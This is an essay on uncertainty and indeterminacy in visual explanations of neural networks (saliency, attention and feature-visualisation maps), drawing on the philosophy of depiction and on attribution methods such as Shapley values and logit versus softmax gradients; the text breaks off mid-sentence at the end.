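# Uncertainty and Indeterminacy in Visual Explanations of Neural Networks

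## What saliency maps, attention maps and feature visualisations show

Visual explanations of neural networks are images that people compute from a trained model to find out what it responds to. Three kinds are common. A saliency map scores each part of an input by its importance to the model's output, and is usually shown as a heatmap. An attention map shows the weights that a network's attention mechanism uses to combine information from different input positions. A feature visualisation is an image generated by optimisation to strongly activate a chosen unit, direction or class output.

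Developers use these pictures to check whether a classifier relies on an object or on its background, and a doctor may see one beside a model's grade for a retinal photograph. The viewer usually sees a single image, which doesn't show how different it might have been with another method, training run or random start. Sometimes this variation reflects ignorance about a fact, and sometimes there is no single fact to show.

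### Scores and gradients

An image classifier is a function. Its input is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and its output is one score per class, which the field calls a logit. A text model works the same way once software has turned each word, or piece of a word, into numbers. The softmax function then converts the scores $S_c$ into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

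With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for greyhound, whippet and cat, the softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%.

The gradient of a score has one entry per input number. The entry $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes when $x_i$ alone changes very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all the entries, by the same procedure used in training.

An explanation can target either a class's score or its probability, and both choices are defensible. If the whippet score above drops from 1 to −3, the greyhound probability rises from 67% to 88% even though the greyhound score has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) therefore used scores to synthesise images of a class. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) instead explained the softmax value of a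 "fireboat" prediction, because it also reflects what distinguishes that label from the others.

### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of a class score with respect to the image's pixels. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, where the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image $I_0$, and the weights of that function are the gradient at $I_0$. They took the absolute value of each entry and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. Each final map was the average of ten maps computed on cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

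A gradient map shows only which pixels would change the score most if each changed by a tiny amount. These can differ a lot from the pixels the score depends on overall. If the network's response to a feature has levelled off, the gradient can be near zero even though removing the feature entirely would change the score a lot.

Occlusion directly tests the effect of a larger change to the image. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In this test, removing a region means replacing it with grey.

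Grad-CAM works partway up the network. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each a small grid of responses to one learned pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, averaged the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get one weight per map, added up the maps with those weights, and set negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

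A Grad-CAM map shows where in the image the layer detected patterns that count towards the class. For the networks used in the Grad-CAM paper, the map is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to cover the photograph. The soft outline of a highlighted region therefore comes largely from interpolation and is a poor guide to where the evidence stops. The three methods can disagree about the same image, which is unsurprising because they measure different things.

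### Attention maps

In some networks, an attention step gives each position a weighted average of information from the others. The weights are positive and sum to one, so they are easy to plot. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) displayed them as a matrix, with a row for each translated word and a column for each source word. When the system translated "the man" as "l'homme", it put weight on both English words while producing "l'", which makes sense because the French article depends on the noun.

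*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats them like words. An extra position, the class token, gathers information from the patches and feeds the classifier. Arranging the class token's attention weights in the patches' original layout gives a heatmap. But each layer has several attention heads running in parallel, and each head gives a different heatmap. The large version has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so one image has 384 possible maps.

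Attention rollout is a common way to merge them. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) sets it out, one mixes each layer's attention matrix $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ half and half with the identity matrix, which stands for information that stays at its own position, and then multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I$$

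The method is still used on current architectures. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to the last layers of the image encoder in Gemma 3, a model that takes both images and text, then enlarges the grid and normalises each map.

An attention map shows which positions the network drew information from. The calculation doesn't use class scores, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, attention rollout gives the same map for "cat" and "dog", whereas Grad-CAM would give two different maps.

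### Feature visualisations

Feature visualisation leaves the network fixed and changes the image. Starting from random noise or a blank image $x$, the procedure computes the gradient of a unit's activation $f(x)$ and moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

After many steps the image activates the unit strongly, but it is rarely the image that activates it most. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the optimisation problem is in general non-convex, meaning it can have many separate peaks. Climbing the gradient reaches only one of them.

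Without constraints, the method also tends to produce fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but doesn't look like anything in a photograph. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reviews the remedies, such as penalties on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and small random shifts and rotations at every step. *SALVE* (2025) uses both to visualise features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations through a small number of active components. The resulting image depends on both the unit and the constraints.

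A feature visualisation is meant to show what kind of input strongly activates a part of the network. It does not involve any particular photograph, so it cannot explain why a model called a given dog a greyhound.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A visual explanation can look sensible and still misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that confusing the two is dangerous. They gave the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

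They also imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because nicer-looking heatmaps accompany correct answers, yet none of the heatmaps reflects the model's computation. So neither an expert's approval nor better decisions by users shows that an explanation is faithful to the model.

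More direct tests change the input, for example by deleting the parts with the highest scores and checking whether the output changes. Deletion tests usually assume that the parts contribute independently, which is often false in a deep network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem, since the available tests are proxies with different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg recommended asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. That seems right, because any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

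### Three meanings of "uncertainty"

Prediction uncertainty is a model's uncertainty about its answer. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a dog photograph that a network labels "greyhound" with a probability of only 35%. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) divides prediction uncertainty into a part due to the data and a part due to the model, and rejects an explanation when the model's part is high. Uncertainty about the prediction may therefore be related to uncertainty about the explanation, but a heatmap does not show it, because after the usual rescaling the map for a 35% prediction is as bright as the map for a 99% one.

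Explanation uncertainty means not knowing the right explanation when one exists. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on randomly altered copies of an input. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that LIME's ranking of the features can change considerably with the random draws and the number of copies. Like a poll of fifty voters, the estimate is shaky, but more samples would bring it closer to a definite value as long as LIME's other settings stay fixed.

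Indeterminacy arises when the question and the facts about the model do not determine a single correct explanation. Grain inspectors downgrade barley as "skinned" when at least a third of the husk is missing. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect this damage, then asked whether a correct explanation should highlight the bare area or its border. Suppose the network responds to the contrast between bare grain and husk. A contrast depends on both sides, so even complete knowledge of the network would not settle which pixels to colour. A narrower question, such as how far the predicted probability of skinning falls when a grey square covers the bare area, would have an answer.

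It can be hard to tell which of the last two is at work. Raw gradient maps are full of scattered bright pixels that look random, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) wrote in *SmoothGrad* that one cannot determine in advance whether this noise reflects how the network classifies or has a more superficial cause. The gradient is exact, but it is unclear whether sensitivity to tiny changes is a good stand-in for importance. That depends partly on the network and partly on what one means by importance.

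### From numbers to a picture

Even when the scores are undisputed, someone has to decide how to show them as colours, starting with whether to keep their sign. Taking absolute values hides which pixels raise the class score and which lower it. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer pictures on ordinary photographs, where a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. For white digits on black, however, the sign is informative.

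Clipping replaces every score above some limit, often the 99th percentile, with the limit itself. Min-max normalisation then stretches the scores $M$ to fill the range from 0 to 1:

$$M' = \frac{M - \min M}{\max M - \min M}$$

Smoothing may come before or after these steps. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several copies of the input, typically about 50, each with random noise added, which changes the quantity displayed. Blurring a finished map only spreads its existing values across nearby pixels. The colour scale is applied last.

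A four-pixel image can show how much this matters. Suppose pixels A and B are in the top row, C and D are in the bottom row, and their scores are −0.44, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.48, respectively.

| Rendering | A | B | C | D | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores ÷ largest magnitude, blue to red | −0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | One blue pixel against three red |
| Absolute values ÷ largest, black to white | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | Flat, all four nearly white |
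| Absolute values, min-max, black to white | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | Decisive, D white and B black |
| Absolute values, clipping at 0.44, min-max, black to white | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | A and D tie |
| Average across each row, then absolute values ÷ largest, black to white | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Top row nearly black, bottom row white |

A reader of the third row would conclude that D matters and B does not, although their scores differ by only 0.08. In the last row, A and B nearly cancel because the averaging came before the absolute value. If the absolute value had come first, the top row would have been 0.93 and the picture would have looked flat again.

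Unlike the flat map, real maps usually have a few pixels with enormous scores. When Sundararajan and colleagues made brightness proportional to score in their fireboat example, only about the top 500 pixels were visible, and these held 7.7% of the total score. Across the methods they examined, showing 80% of the total would have required about 150,000 of a million pixels. They therefore clipped the scores at the 99th percentile. This raised the brightness of the faintest pixel among those carrying three quarters of the total from about 10 to about 50 out of 255, enough to tell it from black. Clipping also makes the top 1% of pixels all look the same.

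Normalisation also removes information about strength. If each map has its own scale, the maximum of a weak map gets the same shade as the maximum of a strong one, so Tětková and colleagues used a single scale for a whole set of maps. Scaling each map separately is still normal practice in research. The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values and applies min-max scaling to every map before any measurement, so that its metrics compare where the relevance lies. That is a reasonable aim, but this processing discards the sign and overall magnitude of the relevance.

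A colour's meaning depends on a display convention, which is a rule, stated in a legend or learned, for what a visual feature stands for. This convention can change within a single figure. In the opening figure of the *Grad-CAM* paper, red marks a high score for the class in the Grad-CAM panels, but blue marks evidence for the class in the neighbouring occlusion panels. Selvaraju and colleagues explain this in the caption, but a reader who skipped it would take the occlusion panels to mean the opposite.

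## How much a picture can leave undecided

An ordinary heatmap gives every pixel a shade, even where another run of the method would have produced a very different score. Whether a heatmap could instead leave some scores open depends partly on what pictures in general can leave open. Philosophers have argued about this in work on depiction, the kind of representation specific to pictures. A painting of a seated woman and a written description of her can both symbolise despair, but only the painting can depict her.

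A picture's content is how it represents things as being. The dispute is about how specific that content has to be. If pictures must always be specific, a heatmap will be specific even where its maker has no grounds for that specificity.

### Hopkins on outline shape

Hopkins (1995), in *Explaining Depiction*, held that a picture, unlike a sentence, can't represent a table without giving further detail about it. Any picture of a table shows a table of some narrower kind, perhaps one with three legs and a square top. But the detail a picture can give is also limited, so no picture fixes a table's exact shape. Hopkins called depicted properties "reasonably determinate", where a property is more determinate the fewer ways there are of having it. He admitted that it is hard to say exactly how much detail a picture must give.

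His explanation starts with someone who looks at a pyramid through a misty window and traces its contours on the glass. The tracing is flat and colourless, so it shares neither the pyramid's colour nor its three-dimensional shape. What it does share is the angle it takes up at the eye. An object of width $w$, seen face-on at distance $d$, subtends the angle

$$\theta = 2\arctan\frac{w}{2d}$$

so a wall 100 metres wide at 500 metres and a mark 10 centimetres wide at 50 centimetres both subtend about 11 degrees. Putting together the angles in all planes gives a solid angle, which Hopkins calls the object's outline shape at that point. On his account, to see a pyramid in the tracing is to experience the tracing as resembling a pyramid in outline shape.

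He then argues that any experience of resemblance can be indeterminate only up to a point. Someone can see a rock as resembling a face without seeing it as resembling one exactly specified face. But nobody, he says, can see something as resembling an irregular polyhedron of no more particular shape. The same limit therefore applies to the outline shape that a viewer sees in a picture. It also applies to other properties, because they vary with outline shape. A horse's outline changes with the position of its legs, the length of its mane and the presence of a saddle, so a viewer who sees a fairly specific outline also sees a fairly specific horse.

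This account explains well how a limit on one property leads to limits on others. It explains less about why the first limit exists, since the claim about polyhedra is based on what people find when they try to imagine the case.

Outline shape alone also leaves a lot undecided. In *Seven Puzzles of Pictorial Content*, Greenberg (2013) imagines drawing a cube from directly opposite one face, and then a long box from directly opposite its short end. Both drawings are perfectly accurate, and both are the same square, which raises the question of whether one depicts a cube and the other a box. The same puzzle arises with an Ames room, a distorted room that looks normal from one viewing position, because a drawing made from that position can be identical to a drawing of an ordinary room.

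The philosopher John Kulvicki, commenting on Greenberg's puzzles, suggested that geometry gives a picture only a skeleton of content, which viewers flesh out using habit and context. If Ames rooms were as common as ordinary rooms, people might take the drawing to be indeterminate between the two. If he is right, how much a picture leaves undecided depends partly on its viewers.

### Dennett, Goodman and two replies

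Some philosophers think that pictures leave less open than this. According to Hopkins, Daniel Dennett argued in 1969 that a picture leaves a table's shape indeterminate only when it gives the table some other property that obscures the shape, such as being covered by a tablecloth. Dominic Lopes later drew on Dennett's idea and gave the example of a picture of a man whose hat covers his whole scalp, which leaves open whether he is bald.

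Dennett's rule is hard to extend beyond shape. As Hopkins points out, a charcoal drawing is neutral about colour. A charcoal drawing of a robin leaves open whether the bird's breast is red, even though nothing in the scene covers it. Even for shape, someone who accepts the rule would have to say that a child's wobbly drawing of a house represents a house with wobbly walls, and that nearly every quick sketch misrepresents its subject.

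Nelson Goodman thought that in pictorial systems, unlike languages, the tiniest differences in many properties of a mark change what it represents. Hopkins takes this to commit Goodman to a similar conclusion, that pictorial content is fully determinate. But on this rough statement of Goodman's theory, that follows only if each mark also stands for a single value. Suppose a shade of 0.70 on a heatmap stands for any score between 0.65 and 0.75, and a shade of 0.71 for any score between 0.66 and 0.76. Every difference in shade then matters, yet no shade stands for an exact score. In most heatmaps each shade does stand for a single value, because the colour bar pairs it with one number.

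Kulvicki's *Images, Generally Speaking* offers an account of how a picture can have both exact and general content. He starts with a photograph of a brightly coloured installation. Discarding the hues leaves a greyscale image that still represents the installation but carries no information about its colours. Blurring removes fine spatial detail, and cropping removes part of the scene. Each change leaves an interpretable picture with a less specific version of the original content. Such changes are much more likely to make writing uninterpretable, and blurring an inscription can turn it into nonsense.

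Kulvicki concludes that the original photograph already represents things at several levels, such as a specific magenta and also simply red. A description that uses the word "chartreuse", by contrast, does not also represent its object as yellow, even though all chartreuse things are yellow. His point also applies to graphs and temperature maps. On a temperature map, one person can read off the temperature at a particular town and another can look for the general pattern of warm and cold.

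A saliency map can be read coarsely, without relying on its exact scores. For example, a score of 0.83 on a dog's ear may be an accident of one run, even though the head scores higher than the grass in every run. A cautious reader could rely only on the comparison between head and grass, but nothing in the map indicates how coarsely to read it.

The puzzle of the speckled hen raises the same issue for seeing itself. Someone glances at a hen and sees that it has many speckles, but can't say how many. If visual experience were like a photograph, it would include the exact number. In *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, Munton rejects the "pictorialist" assumption behind this, that people see general properties only by way of more specific ones. Munton argues that vision often starts from uncertainty and can pick up a general property when more specific information is missing.

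People may be able to see that a hen has many speckles without seeing any particular number. This could be true of perception without being true of photographs, but it raises some difficulty for Hopkins, who makes a picture's content depend on what viewers can see in it. Perhaps they can likewise see a horse in a picture without seeing any further detail about it. Hopkins considered the related case of a quick glimpse at a picture. He replied that seeing something in a surface includes being aware of the patterned surface, which takes more than a glimpse. His reply gives a reason to think the viewer must take in the surface in some detail, but less clearly a reason to think the horse must be detailed too. People who look at heatmaps seem to have experiences like this, where the surface is more detailed than what they see in it. A map of 224 by 224 pixels assigns an exact shade to each of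 about 50,000 pixels, and its viewer may come away thinking only that the head mattered.

### Indeterminate content and represented indeterminacy

A picture can leave something open without representing it as open. One way to make this exact is to treat a picture's content as a set $C$, containing every possible situation that fits the picture. Grzankowski, in *Pictures Have Propositional Content*, leans towards a view of this kind. Let $P$ be the set of situations in which the man in the hat is bald. The picture leaves his baldness open because some situations in $C$ belong to $P$ and some do not:

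$$C \cap P \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad C \setminus P \neq \varnothing$$

But $C$ also contains situations in which the man's barber knows that he is bald. A picture that represented his baldness as unknown would have to rule those out. If $U$ is the set of situations in which nobody knows whether he is bald, the picture's content would have to satisfy $C \subseteq U$, which is a much stronger condition. Representing that there is no fact to know would require another set. A hat alone does not make the portrait represent his baldness in either way.

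Blur is hard to interpret because it can produce any of these contents. Suppose a bright region in a saliency map fades out across a band ten pixels wide. The table lists four things the fading might mean and what would make the map wrong in each case.

| Meaning of the blurred edge | The map is wrong if |
|---|---|
| Fine detail is missing | the edge lies outside the band |
| The score falls gradually | the score drops abruptly |
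| The position of the edge is unknown | someone knows where the edge is |
| No single edge is correct | the question and the facts about the model fix one edge |

People have learned from photographs to read blur as missing detail, as when a lens is out of focus, or as a gradual edge, as with fog. Blur needs a display convention to mark ignorance or the absence of a fact, though readers might learn that convention quickly. The soft outlines of an enlarged Grad-CAM map reflect missing detail, but a viewer could easily read them as gradual edges.

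Even a simple loss of detail can mislead, depending on how the reader interprets the picture. Consider five pixels in a row with scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. Replacing each score with the average over the pixel and its neighbours gives 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 0. The blurred map is false if the reader takes the second number to be the second pixel's own score, which is zero, but it is true and simply less specific if the reader knows that each number is a local average. So Kulvicki's claim that blurring removes content without distorting the rest holds for heatmaps only if readers adjust to the coarser scale.

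In *Blur as Vagueness*, Jordi Cat (2017) distinguishes seeing an image vaguely, as a short-sighted person sees a sharp map, from seeing a vague image, which a person with perfect eyesight can do clearly. Cat treats blur as a challenge to the assumption that pictures have precise content of a single kind. He also distinguishes imprecision from inaccuracy, and notes that a measurement can be imprecise before anyone can determine that it is inaccurate. In the five-pixel example, the blurred map is imprecise for one reader and inaccurate for the other.

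An image can be vague without being blurry. In *Epistemology, Aesthetics and Pragmatics of Scientific and Other Images*, Cat locates vagueness in the way people categorise images, and heatmaps can be vague in this sense. Even when every pixel has an exact score and a crisp colour, the extent of "the important region" is vague because no score marks where importance begins. Adding decimal places wouldn't settle this. Someone would have to choose a threshold, and a reader who sees a sharp contour there may mistake that choice for a discovery about the model.

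### Whether a heatmap depicts anything

These arguments concern depiction, and heatmaps may not be depictions. Hopkins holds that pictures can depict only what people can see. Importance to a model's output has no visual appearance, so on his view no picture could depict it.

Hopkins discusses a close parallel, the diagram of a magnetic field. He concludes from his theory that the diagram does not depict the field, though it seems natural to say that it does. The field is invisible, and nobody can experience the diagram as resembling something with no visible outline. The diagram may instead depict something visible, such as the pattern that iron filings would form on a sheet of paper, and represent the field in some other way. It could do so by making use of a resemblance in outline shape, and this kind of representation would be a close relative of depiction.

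A saliency map laid over a photograph divides up in a similar way. The photograph depicts a dog. The coloured layer shares the photograph's layout, so its spatial part is closely related to depiction, but its colours are less closely related. They work more like an example that Hopkins uses against Goodman, a graph of a colourless gas's temperature in which the height, thickness and hue of the line all carry information. Small differences in the line matter, as Goodman requires, but the graph does not depict anything.

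Feature visualisations may not depict what people see in them. For Hopkins, a surface depicts a dog only if viewers would see a dog in it under suitable conditions, and only if this is because someone intended it or because a dog caused it in roughly the way that objects cause photographs. People do see dogs' faces in some feature visualisations, but the optimisation procedure has no such intention, and no particular dog was photographed to make the image. Unless the photographs in the training data provide the right kind of causal link, the face is more like one seen in frost on a window.

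Sartori (2025), in *Why We Love Pictures (for the Wrong Reasons)*, gives a reason to think it matters little whether the word "depict" applies to scientific images. His example is the picture of the black hole M87*, which researchers made by combining the results of several algorithms. He describes it as basically a heatmap. If it represented the black hole by looking like it, it would falsely show the black hole as a reddish-yellow doughnut in the middle of nothing. Its colours stand for levels of radiation, and a viewer has to know this to learn anything from it.

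Sartori separates two steps in reading a picture like the black-hole image. An interpretation turns colours into quantities, here levels of radiation. A key then turns properties of the resulting heatmap into claims about the object, for instance by multiplying distances in the picture by a scale factor. Blur also needs a key. The black-hole researchers deliberately gave up precision to gain reliability, so anyone who wants finer detail would have to undo the blur.

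For a gradient map, the interpretation links each colour to a gradient, and a colour bar can make this link explicit. The key links the gradient to the importance of a pixel, which is much harder to justify because a feature that matters a lot can have a small gradient. Two people can therefore agree on every number in the map and still disagree about how important each pixel is.

According to Sartori, the way such a picture came about justifies the conclusions people draw from it. The object must affect the picture reliably, so that a different object would have produced a different picture. This is harder to establish when the chain from object to picture is longer and more complicated. The same applies to things that are not pictures, such as thermometers and litmus paper.

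Saliency maps do unusually well on part of this test, because software computes a gradient map directly from the network, with no atmosphere or faulty telescope in between. But this supports only the interpretation, not the key. If the method draws random samples, those draws are part of the map's history, and a viewer who doesn't know about them can't judge from the finished image which details would reappear in another run.

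Perhaps the image's shading could itself show how reliable a score is. The score is a property of an image region, and its reliability seems to be a property of that property. People already take diagrams and maps to represent properties of properties. In *Depicting Properties' Properties* (2021), Kulvicki argues that pictures can depict them too, and that resemblance theories need to change to allow for this. If so, the extra level does not in principle prevent an image from showing a score's reliability.

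The amount by which a score varies between runs is no more visible than the score, so Hopkins would still deny that shading could depict it. The variation is also a property of a whole collection of maps, so examining one score more closely would never reveal it. A legend could still assign shading to reliability, but these difficulties suggest that the meaning would come from the legend, and that a viewer who had not read it would probably take a pale patch for a low score.

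### Silence and denial

Critics can accuse a single saliency map of hiding uncertainty, but its defenders can reply that leaving uncertainty out of a picture is not the same as denying it. This reply has good support in the philosophy of pictures. Grzankowski observes that a landscape without unicorns does not depict that there are no unicorns. Even a picture of a red object does not quite depict it as not green, because it would then also depict it as not blue, not square and so on without end.

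Tim Crane and Mark Sainsbury went further and argued that because pictures cannot negate anything, their content cannot be true or false. Grzankowski thinks this confuses a limit on what pictures can express with the nature of what they do express. He grants that pictures cannot negate by depiction alone, but says conventions can make up for this. People could agree, for example, that a "~" in the top left corner means things are not as the picture shows.

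Pictures are similarly limited in expressing the kind of uncertainty we state with "or". Richard Heck, whom Grzankowski quotes, observed that no map is the disjunction of his own mental map of Boston and his wife's. Suppose that one run of a saliency method gives a dog's left ear a score of 1 and the right ear 0, and another run gives the reverse. Someone who trusts the two runs equally may want to express that one ear or the other matters. Averaging gives both ears 0.5, which is a third claim that neither run supports. However, Westerhoff (2005), in *Logical Relations between Pictures*, defines disjunctions and negations of pictures and argues that they correspond to natural ways of thinking about pictures. These definitions leave open whether a viewer would recognise a single heatmap as a disjunction.

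The defence that a picture can omit something without denying it is weaker for heatmaps than for landscapes, because heatmaps depend on conventions that can make an omission mean absence. If a road map's legend includes a symbol for railway stations, readers can infer that a village without the symbol has no station. Similarly, a dark region on a heatmap means that the score there is near zero, not that it wasn't measured. The usual colour bar has no symbol for uncertainty, so a standard heatmap leaves open how reliable its scores are. But if a laboratory began marking unreliable regions, readers would have reason to take unmarked regions as reliable.

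The map also specifies a score. Suppose it gives the dog's head 0.9, and another run would have given 0.2. If each map represents only what the method produced on that run, both are correct. If they represent how much the head matters to the model, on a fixed scale, then 0.9 rules out 0.2 and at most one of the maps is right. Lopes's examples blur the difference between leaving a property open and ruling it out. A hat in a picture can leave open whether its wearer is bald, but Lopes also calls a picture of a tomato that is red all over "non-committal" about its being green, even though such a tomato cannot also be green all over. A score of 0.9 on a fixed scale rules out other scores in the same way.

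A picture can also mislead without denying anything. Paul Grice's theory of implicature describes how people communicate more than they state. For example, a referee who praises only a candidate's handwriting suggests there is little else to praise. Grzankowski notes that philosophers have applied the theory to pictures. A reader might reason that a developer who knew the map changed a lot between runs would have mentioned it, and conclude that it doesn't change much. If it does, the map has given a false impression although nothing in it is false.

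The charge succeeds only if many readers take the map to be about the model's reasons, read its shades more finely than the method warrants, or treat the lack of a warning as a sign of stability. Seeing the variation would also have to change those readers' conclusions. The defence succeeds only if readers know that the map is one of several the method could have produced, and avoid conclusions that depend on its details. This is probably true of a developer who has rerun the method fifty times, but harder to believe of a doctor who sees one map beside the grade for a retinal photograph.

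## Why one prediction yields many saliency maps

Anyone who makes a saliency map for one photograph and one trained network must choose a method, an output to explain, the size of the image parts to score and often a second image for comparison. A different choice can give a very different map for the same network and photograph. Some of these differences are errors, but many arise because the maps correctly measure different things.

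### Four ways to credit two inputs

Consider a fire alarm with two smoke detectors, which sounds when either of them detects smoke. Write $a$ and $b$ for the detectors' signals, each 0 without smoke and 1 with it. The alarm's output is then

$$f(a,b) = \max(a,b)$$

Both detectors now sense smoke, so $a = b = 1$ and the alarm sounds. How much did each detector matter, compared with a smoke-free baseline of 0?

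Disconnecting one detector sets its signal to 0, but the alarm still sounds because of the other, so both detectors score 0 when the score measures the effect of removal. Both score 1 when it instead measures the effect of connecting a detector by itself, because connecting only $a$ or only $b$ raises the output from 0 to 1.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the gains from cooperation, averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. In the alarm example, the detector added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets an average of 1/2. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, lists four conditions and notes that only this rule satisfies all four. An input that never makes a difference gets no credit, interchangeable inputs get equal credit, the credits add up to the total change in output, and the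 credits for a weighted sum of functions equal the same weighted sum of the credits for each function. The second and third conditions are enough to give each detector 1/2.

The gradient does not exist at this point. Raising $a$ slightly above 1 raises the maximum by the same amount, but lowering it slightly changes nothing, because $b$ is still 1. Software usually returns a number anyway, chosen by convention.

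The scores disagree even without a tie between the detectors. If $b$ is 0.9 instead of 1, all four scores exist and still differ.

| Question about each input | $a$ and $b$ at (1, 1) | $a$ and $b$ at (1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the output fall without it? | 0 and 0 | 0.1 and 0 |
| How far does it raise the output by itself? | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.9 |
| How much does it add on average over both orders? | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
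| How fast does the output change if it changes slightly? | undefined | 1 and 0 |

Every entry is correct. A technician who wants to remove one detector for repair needs the removal scores. Someone deciding whether a single detector would protect the building needs to know what each can do by itself. Shapley values might suit two tenants who each own one detector and must split the cost of a call-out.

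Many image classifiers take maxima of this kind in their pooling layers. If a network needs only one of a dog's two ears, covering just one doesn't change the output, so an occlusion map leaves both dark. A map made by uncovering one ear at a time would show both as bright.

### Scores, probabilities and the softmax

A developer can explain either a class's logit or its probability, but the logit has a weakness that the probability lacks. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that it is possible to change every logit map without changing a single probability. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, so that $\tilde S_i(x) = S_i(x) + g(x)$. The softmax then gives

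$$\tilde P_i = \frac{e^{S_i + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_i}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_i$$

The factor $e^g$ cancels, so the altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for every image. The gradients of its logits, however, are

$$\nabla \tilde S_i = \nabla S_i + \nabla g$$

and $\nabla g$ now appears in the map for every class. Since $g$ can be any smooth function, it can do a lot of damage. If $g$ is 50 times the brightness of the top left pixel, that pixel gains 50 in every map. If $g = -S_{\text{greyhound}}$, the greyhound logit is 0 for every image and its gradient map is blank, although the network recognises greyhounds as well as before. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on a standard image classifier, where an alteration of this kind strongly distorts the logit heatmaps but leaves the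 probability heatmaps unchanged.

The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so nothing in it favours one $g$ over another. That makes it puzzling that ordinary gradient maps tend to follow the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation is that the logits also define a model of what images look like:

$$p(x, i) = \frac{e^{S_i(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of $S_i$ is then the gradient of $\log p(x \mid i)$, the direction in which the image would become more typical of class $i$. They hypothesised that gradient maps look sensible when this implicit model resembles the real distribution of photographs. In their experiments, training that increased the resemblance made the maps more structured, and training that reduced it did the opposite. If they are right, a clear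 outline of a dog may show what the network has absorbed about dog photographs in general, and not how it tells a greyhound from a whippet.

Explaining the probability removes $g$. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, differentiated the softmax to show this, and Cai wrote the same result in terms of differences between classes:

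$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_j} = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j} - \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_j} \right)$$

Anything that all the logits share cancels inside the brackets. Suppose that brightening a background pixel would raise the greyhound, whippet and cat logits each at a rate of 3. The logit map gives this pixel a score of 3, while the probability map gives it 0, which seems right because brightening it would not change any probability. The formula also holds for Grad-CAM maps before the step that sets negative values to zero. In one of Cai's photographs, the Grad-CAM logit map for "tiger cat" wrongly highlights a boxer dog as well, but the probability map does not.

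However, every term contains the probability of a rival class, so the map fades as the model becomes more confident. The gradient of the target logit is multiplied by $P_c(1 - P_c)$ (*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, 2020), which is 0.22 at a probability of 67% and about 0.01 at 99%. Cai gives an extreme case, a photograph of an axolotl that a network classifies with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The logit map highlights the animal, but the probability map does not. Rescaling can brighten a faint map, but at values this small rounding errors can swamp it.

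Cai proposes explaining the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability. This makes the axolotl visible again, but it also brings back $g$, because the sum contains a raw logit. The log-odds of the class avoid both problems:

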